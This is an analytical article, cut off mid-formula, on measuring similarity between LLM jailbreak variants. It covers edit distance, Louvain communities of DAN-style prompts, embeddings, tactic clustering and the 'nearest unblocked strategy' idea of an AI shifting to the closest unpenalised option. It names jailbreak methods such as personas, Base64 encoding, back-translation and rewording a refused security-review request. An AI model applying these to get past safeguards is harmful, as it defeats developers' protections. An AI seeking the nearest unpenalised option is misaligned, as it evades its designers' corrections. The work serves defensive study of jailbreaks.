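# Defining and measuring the distance between jailbreak variants and families

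## What makes one jailbreak a variant of another?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from very large collections of text, including knowledge that could do harm in the wrong hands. Developers therefore add a later stage, called safety training, in which they use ratings from people or another model to train the system to decline certain kinds of request. According to Fortune (2023), the word "jailbreak" alludes to the ways people get round the restrictions on devices like the iPhone to add their own apps.

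In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attack as replacing a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to avoid, with a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P, whether or not the answer is accurate. It fails if the model refuses, and the outcome is unclear if the model misunderstands, for example by explaining how to make a bath bomb when the question was about a bomb. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

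Developers respond to a jailbreak with a patch, which is any change to the model or its filters meant to block it. Quanta Magazine describes three options. A developer can retrain the model on data free of dangerous ideas, which is hardly practical when the data amount to most of the internet. It can fine-tune the finished model, which is delicate work, or it can add a filter that stops bad prompts before they reach the model. Filters are by far the cheapest option, especially when the jailbreak appears after release, but they have to be smaller and faster than the model they protect, so the model may be able to interpret a prompt that the filter cannot.

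A case from June 2026 shows why the description of a jailbreak matters. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models in response to a report by Amazon researchers on a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the finding was narrow, whereas a universal jailbreak would allow a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30. On the same day, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. The classifier blocks "the specific technique" in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

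The significance of that figure depends on what counts as the specific technique. A test on the original prompts with a few words changed would be far easier to pass than a test on every indirect way of getting the model to look for software flaws. Anthropic does not say in the post which test it ran.

### Template and payload

Many jailbreaks have two parts, a payload and an exploit. The payload is the harmful request, and the exploit, or template, is the reusable text around it. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write a malicious prompt as e ∥ p, an exploit e joined to a payload p. Users of JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks in 2023, posted templates with a placeholder for the payload.

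Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about cooking. One jailbreak template is "You are a ship's cook in a play. Stay in character and answer:" and another is "Write your reply as French verse:". Combining each template with the payloads "How do I make onion soup?" and "Give me the sponge cake recipe." gives four prompts. The two ship's-cook prompts share 13 of their 19 words but ask for different dishes, while the two onion-soup prompts share only the six words of the question. Someone worried about which recipes get out will sort the four by payload, and someone who wants to know which trick worked will sort them by template. A program that compares whole prompts will tend to group them by whichever part is longer, and real templates can run to several paragraphs around a one-line payload.

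Piet and colleagues' Active Monitoring system tests a suspicious prompt by separating the template from the payload, joining the template to several other questions known to be harmful, and checking whether a model answers those too. If it does, the template is getting the model to answer. A single-use jailbreak, built for one payload, would fail this test. Piet and colleagues exclude such jailbreaks, arguing that they take more effort to make and can't be reused.

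Some jailbreaks can't be split into a template and a payload. When an attacker rewrites the request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, the payload itself changes form. The June 2026 case is even harder to split. Willison (2026) quotes Kate Moussouris's account, in which Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but worked on the same material when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps. Neither the plain rewording nor the manual work provides a template that another user could copy and fill in.

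### From distances to families

Calling one jailbreak a variant of another implies that the two are close, so we need a way to measure the distance between them. A distance assigns each pair of prompts a number, which is zero between a prompt and itself and grows as the prompts differ more. Mathematicians also require that the distance from A to B equal the distance from B to A, and that going from A to C through B never be shorter than going directly: d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). Some popular measures for text break this last rule.

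To group jailbreaks into families by distance, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and treat two prompts as variants when their distance falls below it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4, prompt B is an edited copy of prompt A at a distance of 0.3, and prompt C is an edited copy of B, also at a distance of 0.3. Then A and B are variants, and so are B and C. But the distance from A to C can be as high as 0.6, and if it is 0.5, A and C are not variants of each other.

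When prompts A and C each meet the cut-off with B but not with each other, there are two usual ways to group them, and both have drawbacks. The researcher can put all prompts connected by a chain of close pairs into one family. A and C then end up together despite failing the cut-off, and after enough further edits the family may contain two prompts with no words in common. Or the researcher can require every pair in a family to meet the cut-off. B must then go with either A or C, and nothing in this example favours either choice.

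Sorting attacks by label avoids the problem by putting each attack in only one class. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that builds tests for AI systems, sorts attacks that need only one message into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Each attack goes under its dominant mechanism only, so if A shares a class with B, and B with C, then A also shares a class with C. But someone still has to decide which mechanism is dominant in a prompt that combines a persona with an encoding.

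Statistics about a family also depend on which variants it includes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a published ASR often describes only one version of an attack, and proposes reporting two more statistics. Variant sensitivity is (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR, calculated over all the variants, so it is zero when they all have the same ASR. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

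Suppose a family has three variants, each tested on the same ten forbidden requests. The first succeeds on six requests, the second on three others, and the third on one of the first variant's six. The best attack success rate (ASR) is 60% and the mean is 33%, so variant sensitivity (the gap between them divided by the best ASR) is 0.44. Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds, is 90%. Moving the second variant to a different family barely changes sensitivity (0.42) but lowers coverage to 60%, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

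### What could count as close

Researchers have at least seven things they might compare.

- Wording: two jailbreaks are close if they share many of the same words or strings of characters.
- Embedding: they are close if a model turns them into similar lists of numbers, which ought to reflect likeness of meaning as well as of vocabulary.
- Technique: they are close if they use the same method, such as a persona or an encoding, however they phrase it.
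- Cause of failure: they are close if they exploit the same weakness in safety training, for which Wei and colleagues propose two candidates, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.
- Effect inside the model: they are close if they shift the model's internal activity in the same way.
- Response to a patch: they are close if a patch made against one also stops the other.
- Descent: they are close if somebody wrote one by editing the other.

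Two prompts can easily be similar in one of these ways and different in another. "Imagine yourself a galley chef on stage" uses the same technique as the ship's-cook template but shares almost none of its words. Each comparison also needs different evidence. Comparing wording or embeddings requires only the text, comparing effects inside the model requires access to its internals, and comparing responses to a patch requires a patched model to test the prompts on.

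Showing that one jailbreak descends from another requires a record of their history, which exists for some jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) describes successive versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. Later versions succeeded more often than earlier ones, and the most recent succeeded in all 200 attempts. The paper's explanation is that OpenAI had gradually recognised and banned the older patterns, so users kept rewriting them. *Do Anything Now* (2023) follows groups of related prompts, which it calls communities, across platforms. The first prompt of a community named "Basic" appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums or Discord channels about a month later. Websites lagged Reddit and Discord by an average of 23 days. However, some Discord users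 asked others to keep their prompts off public platforms, so the earliest public copy may not be the original.

Unlike closeness, descent is transitive. If jailbreak C is derived from B and B from A, then C descends from A, even if little of A remains in it. Two people can also write almost the same prompt independently, in which case the prompts are close but neither descends from the other.

When nobody recorded the edits, one can try to infer descent from similarity, as malware researchers do. *MalTree* (2026) builds a family tree of 103,883 malware samples from the distances between their embeddings. It then checks part of the tree, the lineage of the Mirai botnet, against the names of the functions that programs import and export, which played no role in building the tree. One pair that the tree joins as parent and child shares 82% of these names, which supports the link. Bashlite, another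 relative, is slightly closer in the tree (an edge of 9.6 versus 10.0) but has an overlap of only 58%. Two other relatives have low overlaps because of how their makers built the files, and only Mirai-specific function names confirm the ancestry of one of them, MooBot. So two independent measures of similarity can rank relatives differently. Jailbreak prompts contain less evidence for checking descent. The nearest equivalent to a Mirai-specific function name might be an invented name like DAN or a copied typing error.

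### The nearest unblocked strategy

Much of the interest in variants comes from a suspicion that patches achieve little. A post on ICLR Blogposts argues that jailbreak research has become a game of whack-a-mole. It contends that there is little merit in showing that a small change to a patched attack gets past the patch, because patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. On this view, a new fictional scenario for role-play or a new encoding adds little that is new. This assumes that attacks should be compared by technique. The wording of a new scenario could be very different from that of the old ones, and whether the old patch covers it has to be tested. The post also reports that some colleagues think incremental work still builds up a community and its knowledge.

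The suspicion has a more general form in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2015, and the original statement is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a system ranks option X highest, and its programmers add a penalty P to rule X out. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. In Arbital's running example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalize a list of known drugs, it considers researching a new one.

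On round i, the system maximizes a utility function U_i and reaches an undesirable optimum X_i. The programmers add a penalty P_i, which produces U_{i+1}, and for a while the behaviour looks acceptable. Then the system becomes more capable, gains more options, and settles on a new optimum X_{i+1} that differs from X_i only as much as needed to escape P_i.

According to Arbital, the argument depends on three conditions. First, there must be a search that, when X is unavailable, may find something similar that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich to list all the neighbours of X, which is why the problem does not arise in noughts and crosses. Third, the designers must lack an exact test of what they want. A chess program has an exact test for whether a position is won or lost, so its designers don't have to keep patching it.

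Jailbreaks fit these conditions fairly well, except in who searches and what gets patched. In Arbital's story, the AI does the searching and its programmers patch its goals. With jailbreaks, the people who write prompts, or the programs they run, do the searching, and the patch goes onto the model they are attacking. Arbital does extend the idea to human searchers, noting that when the law forbids a profitable practice, the result is very often a near neighbour that barely stays within the letter of the law. But a person with a blocked prompt can also drop it and borrow an unrelated one from a forum, and the argument doesn't establish how often people will do that.

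A patch may also block more than the examples it was built from. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a follow-up post, imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. The post suggests having the robot learn what several such patches have in common, so that it leaves all vases alone. The post's author later commented that they no longer really agreed with it, but the point still applies to jailbreaks, because a classifier trained on examples always generalizes to some extent. Researchers use "patch generalization" to mean how far it generalizes.

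If the idea holds for jailbreaks, the next successful attack after a patch will usually be a near variant of the blocked one. Some evidence suggests this. Piet and colleagues found that the share of jailbreaks missed by a detector trained on one month of data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels, without new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% (at a false alarm rate of 0.1%). That could hardly work unless most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. But part of the dataset consists of daily samples from JailbreakChat, weighted by users' votes, so popular prompts keep recurring. The study also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so it measures drift over time rather than how attackers respond to a patch.

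*Rapid Response* (2024) includes adaptation in its test by design. It gives a defence a few successful examples of an attack strategy, then measures the attack success rate of new attempts, including versions altered to imitate attackers who adapt to new defences. The test can show how a defence copes with the variants the test's designers thought of, but not whether real attackers would have chosen them.

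To test the prediction, researchers must choose the measure and the cut-off, and estimate how close two unrelated jailbreaks would be, before looking at what came next. Otherwise, almost any successor will count as near on one of the seven bases. The DAN series doesn't confirm the prediction, even though its versions descend from one another, because it includes only DAN prompts. If a user gave up on the character after a ban and switched to an encoding, the new jailbreak would not appear in the series.

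## How similar are two jailbreaks in their wording?

The most direct way to compare the wording of two jailbreaks is to count the changes that turn one text into the other. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed. For example, turning "stew" into "steam" takes at least two edits, such as replacing the w with an a and then adding an m.

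For longer texts, a program finds the minimum by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. For "stew" and "steam", the program fills in this table from the top left, and the answer appears in the bottom right corner:

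| | (nothing) | s | t | e | a | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| w | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two edits change far more of a five-letter word than of a prompt of several thousand letters, so the edit count is commonly divided by the length of the longer text. Subtracting the result from one gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For "stew" and "steam", which are two edits apart, the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Some software counts a substitution as two edits and divides by the combined length instead, which gives 1 − 3/9 ≈ 0.67 for the same pair. A similarity cut-off is therefore hard to interpret without the formula behind it.

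Dividing by length has two side effects. First, the normalized distance can violate the triangle inequality, which says that two texts are never further apart than the sum of their distances to a third. The raw edit distance always satisfies it. For example, "ab" and "ba" are each 1/3 from "aba", but they are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. Second, the similarity can't exceed the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, because every extra character in the longer text costs at least one edit. With a cut-off of 0.5, a prompt can never match one more than twice as long, even if the longer prompt contains it word for word.

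### Communities of jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues used edit distance to group jailbreaks shared online. They collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' tags. Three people labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement).

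The jailbreak counts for the 14 sources add up to exactly 1,405, which suggests that a prompt posted in two places counts twice. Counting this way makes sense in a study of how prompts spread, but it means a group's size partly reflects reposting rather than rewriting.

Shen and colleagues calculated the edit similarity of all 986,310 pairs of jailbreaks and linked two prompts whenever their similarity exceeded 0.5. They then divided the resulting network into communities. They used embeddings separately, to compare jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, and not for this grouping.

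To find the communities, they used the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. The method looks for a division with high modularity, meaning that more links fall inside the communities than one would expect by chance. For a network with m links, modularity is

Q = Σ [ L/m − (k/2m)² ],

summed over the communities. L is the number of links inside a community, and k is the total number of link ends attached to its members. The second term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the community if one rewired the network at random while each prompt kept its number of links.

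Suppose six prompts form two triangles joined by a single link, for seven links in total. Treating each triangle as a community gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Treating all six prompts as one community gives Q = 0, so the division into two is better.

Louvain starts with every prompt in its own community. It moves each prompt into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity the most, and continues until no move raises it further. It then merges each community into a single point and repeats the process on the smaller network. The method is fast enough for very large networks (Blondel and colleagues ran it on a web graph of 118 million pages), but it doesn't guarantee finding the division with the highest modularity.

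On the 1,405 jailbreaks, Louvain found 131 communities. Of these, 90.84% had fewer than nine prompts, and the study concentrates on 11 large ones. (The percentage corresponds to 119 small communities, which would leave 12, so one of the figures seems to be off by one.)

An earlier version of the paper shows how long individual communities lasted. It applied the same method to 666 jailbreaks from December 2022 to May 2023 and found 74 communities. The eight largest held about 30% of the prompts:

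| Community | Prompts | Mean length | First seen (2023) | Last seen (2023) | Days | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43 | 415 | January 8 | May 7 | 119 | 0.710 |
| Advanced | 35 | 923 | February 8 | May 7 | 88 | 0.929 |
| Start Prompt | 32 | 1,043 | February 10 | May 7 | 86 | 0.858 |
| Toxic | 23 | 426 | March 11 | April 22 | 42 | 0.725 |
| Opposite | 19 | 443 | January 8 | April 13 | 95 | 0.720 |
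| Anarchy | 18 | 463 | April 3 | April 27 | 24 | 0.683 |
| Guidelines | 17 | 288 | February 16 | April 13 | 56 | 0.590 |
| Virtualization | 9 | 850 | February 28 | May 7 | 68 | 0.975 |

The day counts here are calculated from the dates, because the paper's table appears to swap the figures for Anarchy and Guidelines. Four of the eight communities were last seen on May 7, probably because the data ended then, so they may have lasted longer. In the full year's data, the earliest of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days.

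The Basic community started on Reddit, while Toxic, Opposite and Anarchy circulated mainly on Discord, and the study found Anarchy prompts only there. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks, and FlowGPT accounts for 405 of the year's 1,405. The later version of the paper also discusses two large communities, Exception and Narrative, that were not among the first eight.

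### How much depends on the cut-off

In the study's appendix, Shen and colleagues explain that they chose 0.5 after looking at the cumulative distribution of similarities across all pairs. This cut-off keeps 0.457% of the possible links, or about 4,500. The earlier version gives the same percentage for fewer than half as many prompts, so they may not have recalculated the figure. The appendix doesn't report any check on whether pairs just above 0.5 were edits of one another, or how many communities a cut-off of 0.4 or 0.6 would have produced.

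They compared four algorithms at the 0.5 cut-off. Louvain had the highest modularity, at 0.851, and the other three ranged from 0.803 to 0.845. This is weak grounds for preferring Louvain, because it is designed to maximize modularity. All four found a similar number of communities, between 127 and 140, which is more reassuring, although two algorithms can agree on the number and still group the prompts differently. Modularity also has known problems. For example, an algorithm can find high-modularity communities in a completely random network. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), a retrospective by Louvain's creators, remarks that researchers often treat community detection as synonymous with maximizing modularity, despite its limitations.

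The communities don't correspond neatly to personas. Four of the 11 large ones have "dan" among their top keywords, the words that are more frequent in that community than in the others. In the earlier version, these four include Basic, Start Prompt and Virtualization. Length might explain part of the split. The average Basic prompt is 40% as long as the average Start Prompt and 49% as long as the average Virtualization prompt. If Shen and colleagues divided by the longer length, a typical Basic prompt could not have reached a similarity of 0.5 with a typical prompt from either of the other two, even if the longer prompt contained all of it.

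Someone sorting by technique might also make that split, because Basic prompts rely on the DAN character alone, whereas Virtualization prompts first set up a fictional world and put the attack inside it. But edit distance separates them because their texts differ, and it would also separate a short and a long version of the same technique.

The method can also group together prompts that use different personas. The Basic community's keywords include both "dan" and "dude". In the Toxic community, the most central prompt uses a character called Cortana, while the keywords include "ucar" and "rayx", the names of other characters.

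### Chains of similar prompts

Louvain can put two dissimilar texts in the same community if a chain of similar pairs connects them. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.6, as do B and C, while A and C have only 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network links A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Modularity, which Louvain is designed to maximize, is 0 if all three prompts are grouped together, −0.125 if A and B are grouped without C, and −0.375 if all three are separate. So A and C end up in the same community, although their similarity is well below the cut-off.

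Louvain can break a longer chain at a weak point, as it did with the two triangles, but whether it does depends on the number of links in the whole network. If a single link joins two communities, merging them raises modularity whenever k₁ × k₂ < 2m, where k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of link ends and m is the number of links in the network. Each triangle has seven link ends, so the product is 49. In the network with seven links, 2m is 14 and the triangles stay separate. In a network with 4,500 links, 2m is 9,000, so merging the same two triangles raises modularity. Network scientists call this the resolution limit. Most of the 131 communities are small, so one prompt that borrows from two small families could be enough to merge them.

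The closeness figures in the table give some idea of how often chaining happened. A prompt's closeness is 1 if it links directly to every other member of its community, and lower if reaching some of them takes more than one step. Virtualization's average of 0.975 is exactly what one missing link among its 36 pairs would produce, so nearly all its prompts are similar to one another. Guidelines is much looser, with an average of 0.590. Its members are about 1.7 steps apart on average, so many pairs belong to the same community without meeting the cut-off themselves.

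### Boilerplate and translation

Jailbreaks in the full dataset averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. Much of that length can be text that users copy from one jailbreak to the next, such as instructions on how to format the answer. For example, two 1,000-word prompts might share a 600-word opening and use unrelated techniques in the remaining 400 words. If edits are counted in words rather than characters, at most 400 substitutions turn one prompt into the other, so their similarity is at least 0.6 and they get a link. If one prompt has the shared passage at the end instead, the similarity can fall as low as 0.2, because edit distance has no operation for moving a block of text.

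Translation and thorough paraphrasing have the opposite effect, changing almost every word but keeping the request and the technique. Shen and colleagues, for example, translated jailbreaks into Chinese and back to get them past a newer version of ChatGPT. Encoding changes the text even more. In Base64, "onion soup" becomes "b25pb24gc291cA==", and the edit similarity of the two strings is 0. But if a user encodes only a short payload inside a long English template, the template keeps the similarity high. The prompt would then count as a close variant of the original by edit distance, even though encoding the payload may be what gets it past a filter.

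A link based on edit distance is therefore decent evidence that one text borrows from another, especially when the similarity is far above 0.5. A missing link is much weaker evidence that the texts are unrelated, because a skilled rewriter can remove the resemblance and a less skilled one can lower the similarity just by adding text.

### Near-duplicates in newer collections

*Do Anything Now* describes the jailbreaks of 2023, written mostly for ChatGPT. Researchers have since applied related methods to much larger collections of other kinds of prompts. Comparing every pair is feasible for 1,405 texts, but 2.5 million texts would require about three trillion comparisons. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) therefore uses MinHash, which reduces each prompt to a short signature so that prompts that share many words tend to have matching signatures. An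 index of these signatures finds likely near-duplicates without comparing every pair.

MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number of different items in both together. With a cut-off of 0.8, 66.8% of the roughly 2.5 million image prompts had a near-duplicate, even after exact copies were removed. The three largest clusters contained about a fifth of these prompts. Users who habitually reused their own phrasing wrote over 77% of the near-duplicates. In Shen and colleagues' data, by contrast, 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once.

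*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), which studies how people revise their requests for stories, is closer to the jailbreak study in design. It compares the first 300 tokens of each prompt by their trigrams (runs of three tokens) and links two prompts if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.5. All prompts joined by a chain of links form one cluster, which is not divided further by a method like Louvain. Two of the authors then judged whether sampled pairs were edits of the same base prompt, and they agreed perfectly with each other and with the clustering. The same check might not turn out as well for jailbreaks, since people copy them from strangers and combine parts of several.

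A Jaccard cut-off of 0.5 is also stricter in some cases than an edit-similarity cut-off of 0.5. "How do I make onion soup" and "How do I make leek soup" have an edit similarity of 0.79, but they share two of six trigrams, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The two 1,000-word prompts with 600 words of boilerplate have a trigram similarity of about 0.43 if the rest has nothing in common, so they would be linked under edit similarity but not under Jaccard. Moving the boilerplate to the end hardly changes the trigram similarity, unless the comparison covers only the first 300 tokens.

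Some copies can be identified without a similarity cut-off. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects malicious skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an AI agent can do. It distinguishes skills that are identical byte for byte, identical after tidying line endings and blank space, or similar in template structure, and explicitly avoids combining these into one notion of "same attack". Its core data include 983 records in clusters of exact duplicates, the largest with 54 copies. Applied to the 1,405 jailbreaks, the two tests for identical text would separate plain reposts from edited versions. They might show that a community of 40 prompts contains 40 different texts or only a handful.

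## What do text embeddings group together?

A jailbreak and a thorough paraphrase of it are far apart in edit distance, so researchers who want to catch paraphrases usually use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a model called an encoder produces from a text. The encoder learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

The meaning of a jailbreak includes both its template and its payload, and a text embedding represents both in a single list of numbers. Whether two jailbreaks have close embeddings depends on which part influences the embeddings more.

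### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance. Like normalized edit distance, this distance can break the triangle inequality. Two embeddings at right angles are 1 apart, but each is 0.29 from the embedding halfway between them.

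Take the four cooking prompts from the first section, which combine two templates with two payloads. Suppose an encoder produced just four numbers, for how much a text concerns soup, cake, theatre and verse, and the payload counted twice as much as the template:

| Prompt | Soup | Cake | Theatre | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's cook, soup | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship's cook, cake | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
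| French verse, soup | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French verse, cake | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two soup prompts have a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, the two ship's-cook prompts have 1/5 = 0.2, and prompts that differ in both parts have 0. The entries of real embeddings don't have such clear meanings, but similarity is calculated the same way.

No cut-off sorts the four prompts by template. A cut-off of 0.5 gives two families, soup and cake. Above 0.8, every prompt is its own family, and below 0.2, chains of links join all four into one.

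### Clusters and how to check them

A researcher can also choose the number of clusters, k, instead of a cut-off, and use the k-means algorithm. It starts with k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 2, the tightest division of the four prompts is again soup and cake. The algorithm can also stop at ship's cook and French verse if its starting centres are close to that division, but the texts are then much further from their centres (a total squared distance of 8 instead of 2). Researchers therefore run it from several starting points and keep the tightest result.

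k-means puts every text in some cluster, however odd the text is. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, looks for crowded regions with sparse ones between them. It loosens the cut-off step by step, keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of cut-offs, and labels the remaining texts as noise. The user sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters.

The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its cluster and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. Then

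s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which runs from −1 to 1, and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all texts. If the four prompts are in clusters by dish, each has a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, so the silhouette is 0.78. If they are in clusters by template, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, which gives −0.25. Someone who relied on the silhouette would conclude that the dish is the right way to sort them. A high score is evidence that clusters are distinct, but finding out what distinguishes them takes labels from some other source.

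### Searching near reported jailbreaks

The simplest option is to embed the whole prompt. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a visual tool that does this to find jailbreaks in large logs of chatbot conversations. The tool compares each user message with 666 known jailbreaks from the early version of Shen and colleagues' collection, and shows the highest cosine similarity and the five closest matches. It also joins the user's messages in each conversation, embeds the combined text to map the conversations in two dimensions, and labels the dense regions with their characteristic words.

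The tool has no cut-off below which a prompt counts as new, so the user has to decide. Jin and colleagues describe two experts who made this decision. The first looked at 399 English conversations with GPT-4 that a moderation filter had flagged, and noticed a region of the map, labelled "content-mature-write-discretion", that was well away from the known jailbreaks. In 25 of its 28 conversations, the model had given flagged responses. The prompt the expert examined had no long passage in common with the closest known jailbreak, only scattered words such as "school" and "hair". Both set up a sexual role-play, but the expert judged that they used different strategies and called the prompt a distinct class.

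The second expert searched for conversations in which the model first refused and later complied, and found a prompt that gave ChatGPT a sexual persona. Here too, the prompt shared many words with known jailbreaks but no long passages. The expert concluded that it might be a new variant of them because, like them, it tried to persuade ChatGPT to ignore its guidelines.

The tool produced much the same evidence for both prompts, but one became a new class and the other a possible variant because of how the experts read the strategy. Words like "school" and "hair" belong to the scene the user wanted written, and an embedding of the whole prompt includes that scene. The embeddings still narrowed the search, and eight of the nine experts who tried the tool agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to find.

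The first expert also looked the prompt up online and found that an earlier paper had documented it, although it was missing from the 666. Low similarity to every jailbreak in the reference collection can therefore mean that the collection has a gap.

### Embedding a description of the tactic

A second option is to have a person or another model describe what a jailbreak does, then embed the description. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) applies this to two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful response.

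They then read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. For each of the 16,854 prompts, GPT-4 extracted the plain request and identified the tactics, both those on the list and any new ones. It gave an excerpt showing each tactic, a reason for identifying it and, for new tactics, a definition. This produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt. Many were repeats, so the researchers embedded the definitions and clustered them with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. They used definitions instead of names because GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to tactics with the same definition.

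A definition such as "cloaking harm in humor" leaves out the payload, the length of the prompt and nearly all its wording. It also lets one prompt belong to several clusters, so nobody has to pick its dominant technique. But the clustering depends on which tactics GPT-4 identified and how it phrased their definitions. If GPT-4 described one tactic in two sufficiently different ways, that tactic counts twice.

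The 5,688 clusters are therefore not 5,688 independent ways to jailbreak a model. On their own, the two logs have 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. The sum is only 741 more than the combined count, so few clusters seem to occur in both logs. Either the users of the two services relied on largely different tricks, or a threshold of 0.75 separates descriptions that a person would treat as the same.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* also includes figures for the same 666 jailbreaks that JailbreakHunter uses. These jailbreaks contain 4,378 tactics in 510 clusters, whereas Shen and colleagues divided them into 74 communities by edit distance. The two totals measure different things, since each prompt belongs to one community but has six or seven tactics. The WILDTEAMING researchers conclude that user conversations contain the richest set of tactics, but their sample of conversations has 25 times as many prompts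 as the set of 666, and more prompts will normally yield more clusters. A fairer comparison is between the 666 jailbreaks and the templates from the TrustLLM benchmark, which contain slightly more tactics (4,531) but only 280 clusters.

The researchers went on to combine the mined tactics into new attacks and compared these with attacks from two other automated methods. One is PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising an attack, and the other is AutoDAN, which starts from jailbreaks written by people. For this comparison they embedded whole attacks as well as tactics. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, they found:

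| Method | Average similarity, same request | Average similarity, all requests | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 0.722 | 0.527 | 55 |
| PAIR | 0.790 | 0.530 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.972 | 0.969 | 36 |

The first column compares successful attacks on a single request, and the second pools successful attacks on all of the test's 159 requests. When the requests differ, similarity drops by 0.195 for WildTeaming and 0.260 for PAIR, which suggests that a good part of the similarity comes from the payload. Changing the request makes almost no difference for AutoDAN, probably because its attacks are mostly template with a small payload.

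The last two columns rank the methods differently. AutoDAN's attacks are far less varied than PAIR's when judged by whole-prompt similarity, but they contain more distinct tactics. The same is true for the three other open models the researchers attacked with both methods. A long template can combine many tactics, and attacks that use nearly the same template are close to identical as texts.

The cut-off also affects this comparison. The researchers counted two attacks as different if their similarity was below 0.75, then measured how often each method found one, two, and up to five different successful attacks within 30 tries. Averaged over those five counts, the rate was 88.1% for WildTeaming and 59.5% for PAIR, although PAIR was slightly better at finding a single successful attack (94.3% versus 93.1%). But the average similarity was 0.722 for WildTeaming attacks and 0.790 for PAIR attacks,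 so a cut-off of 0.75 counts a typical pair of WildTeaming attacks as different, but not a typical pair of PAIR attacks. With a cut-off of 0.85, the gap could be much smaller.

### Subtracting the payload

If the payload is the problem, one can try to remove it from the embedding. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, calculate

Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I),

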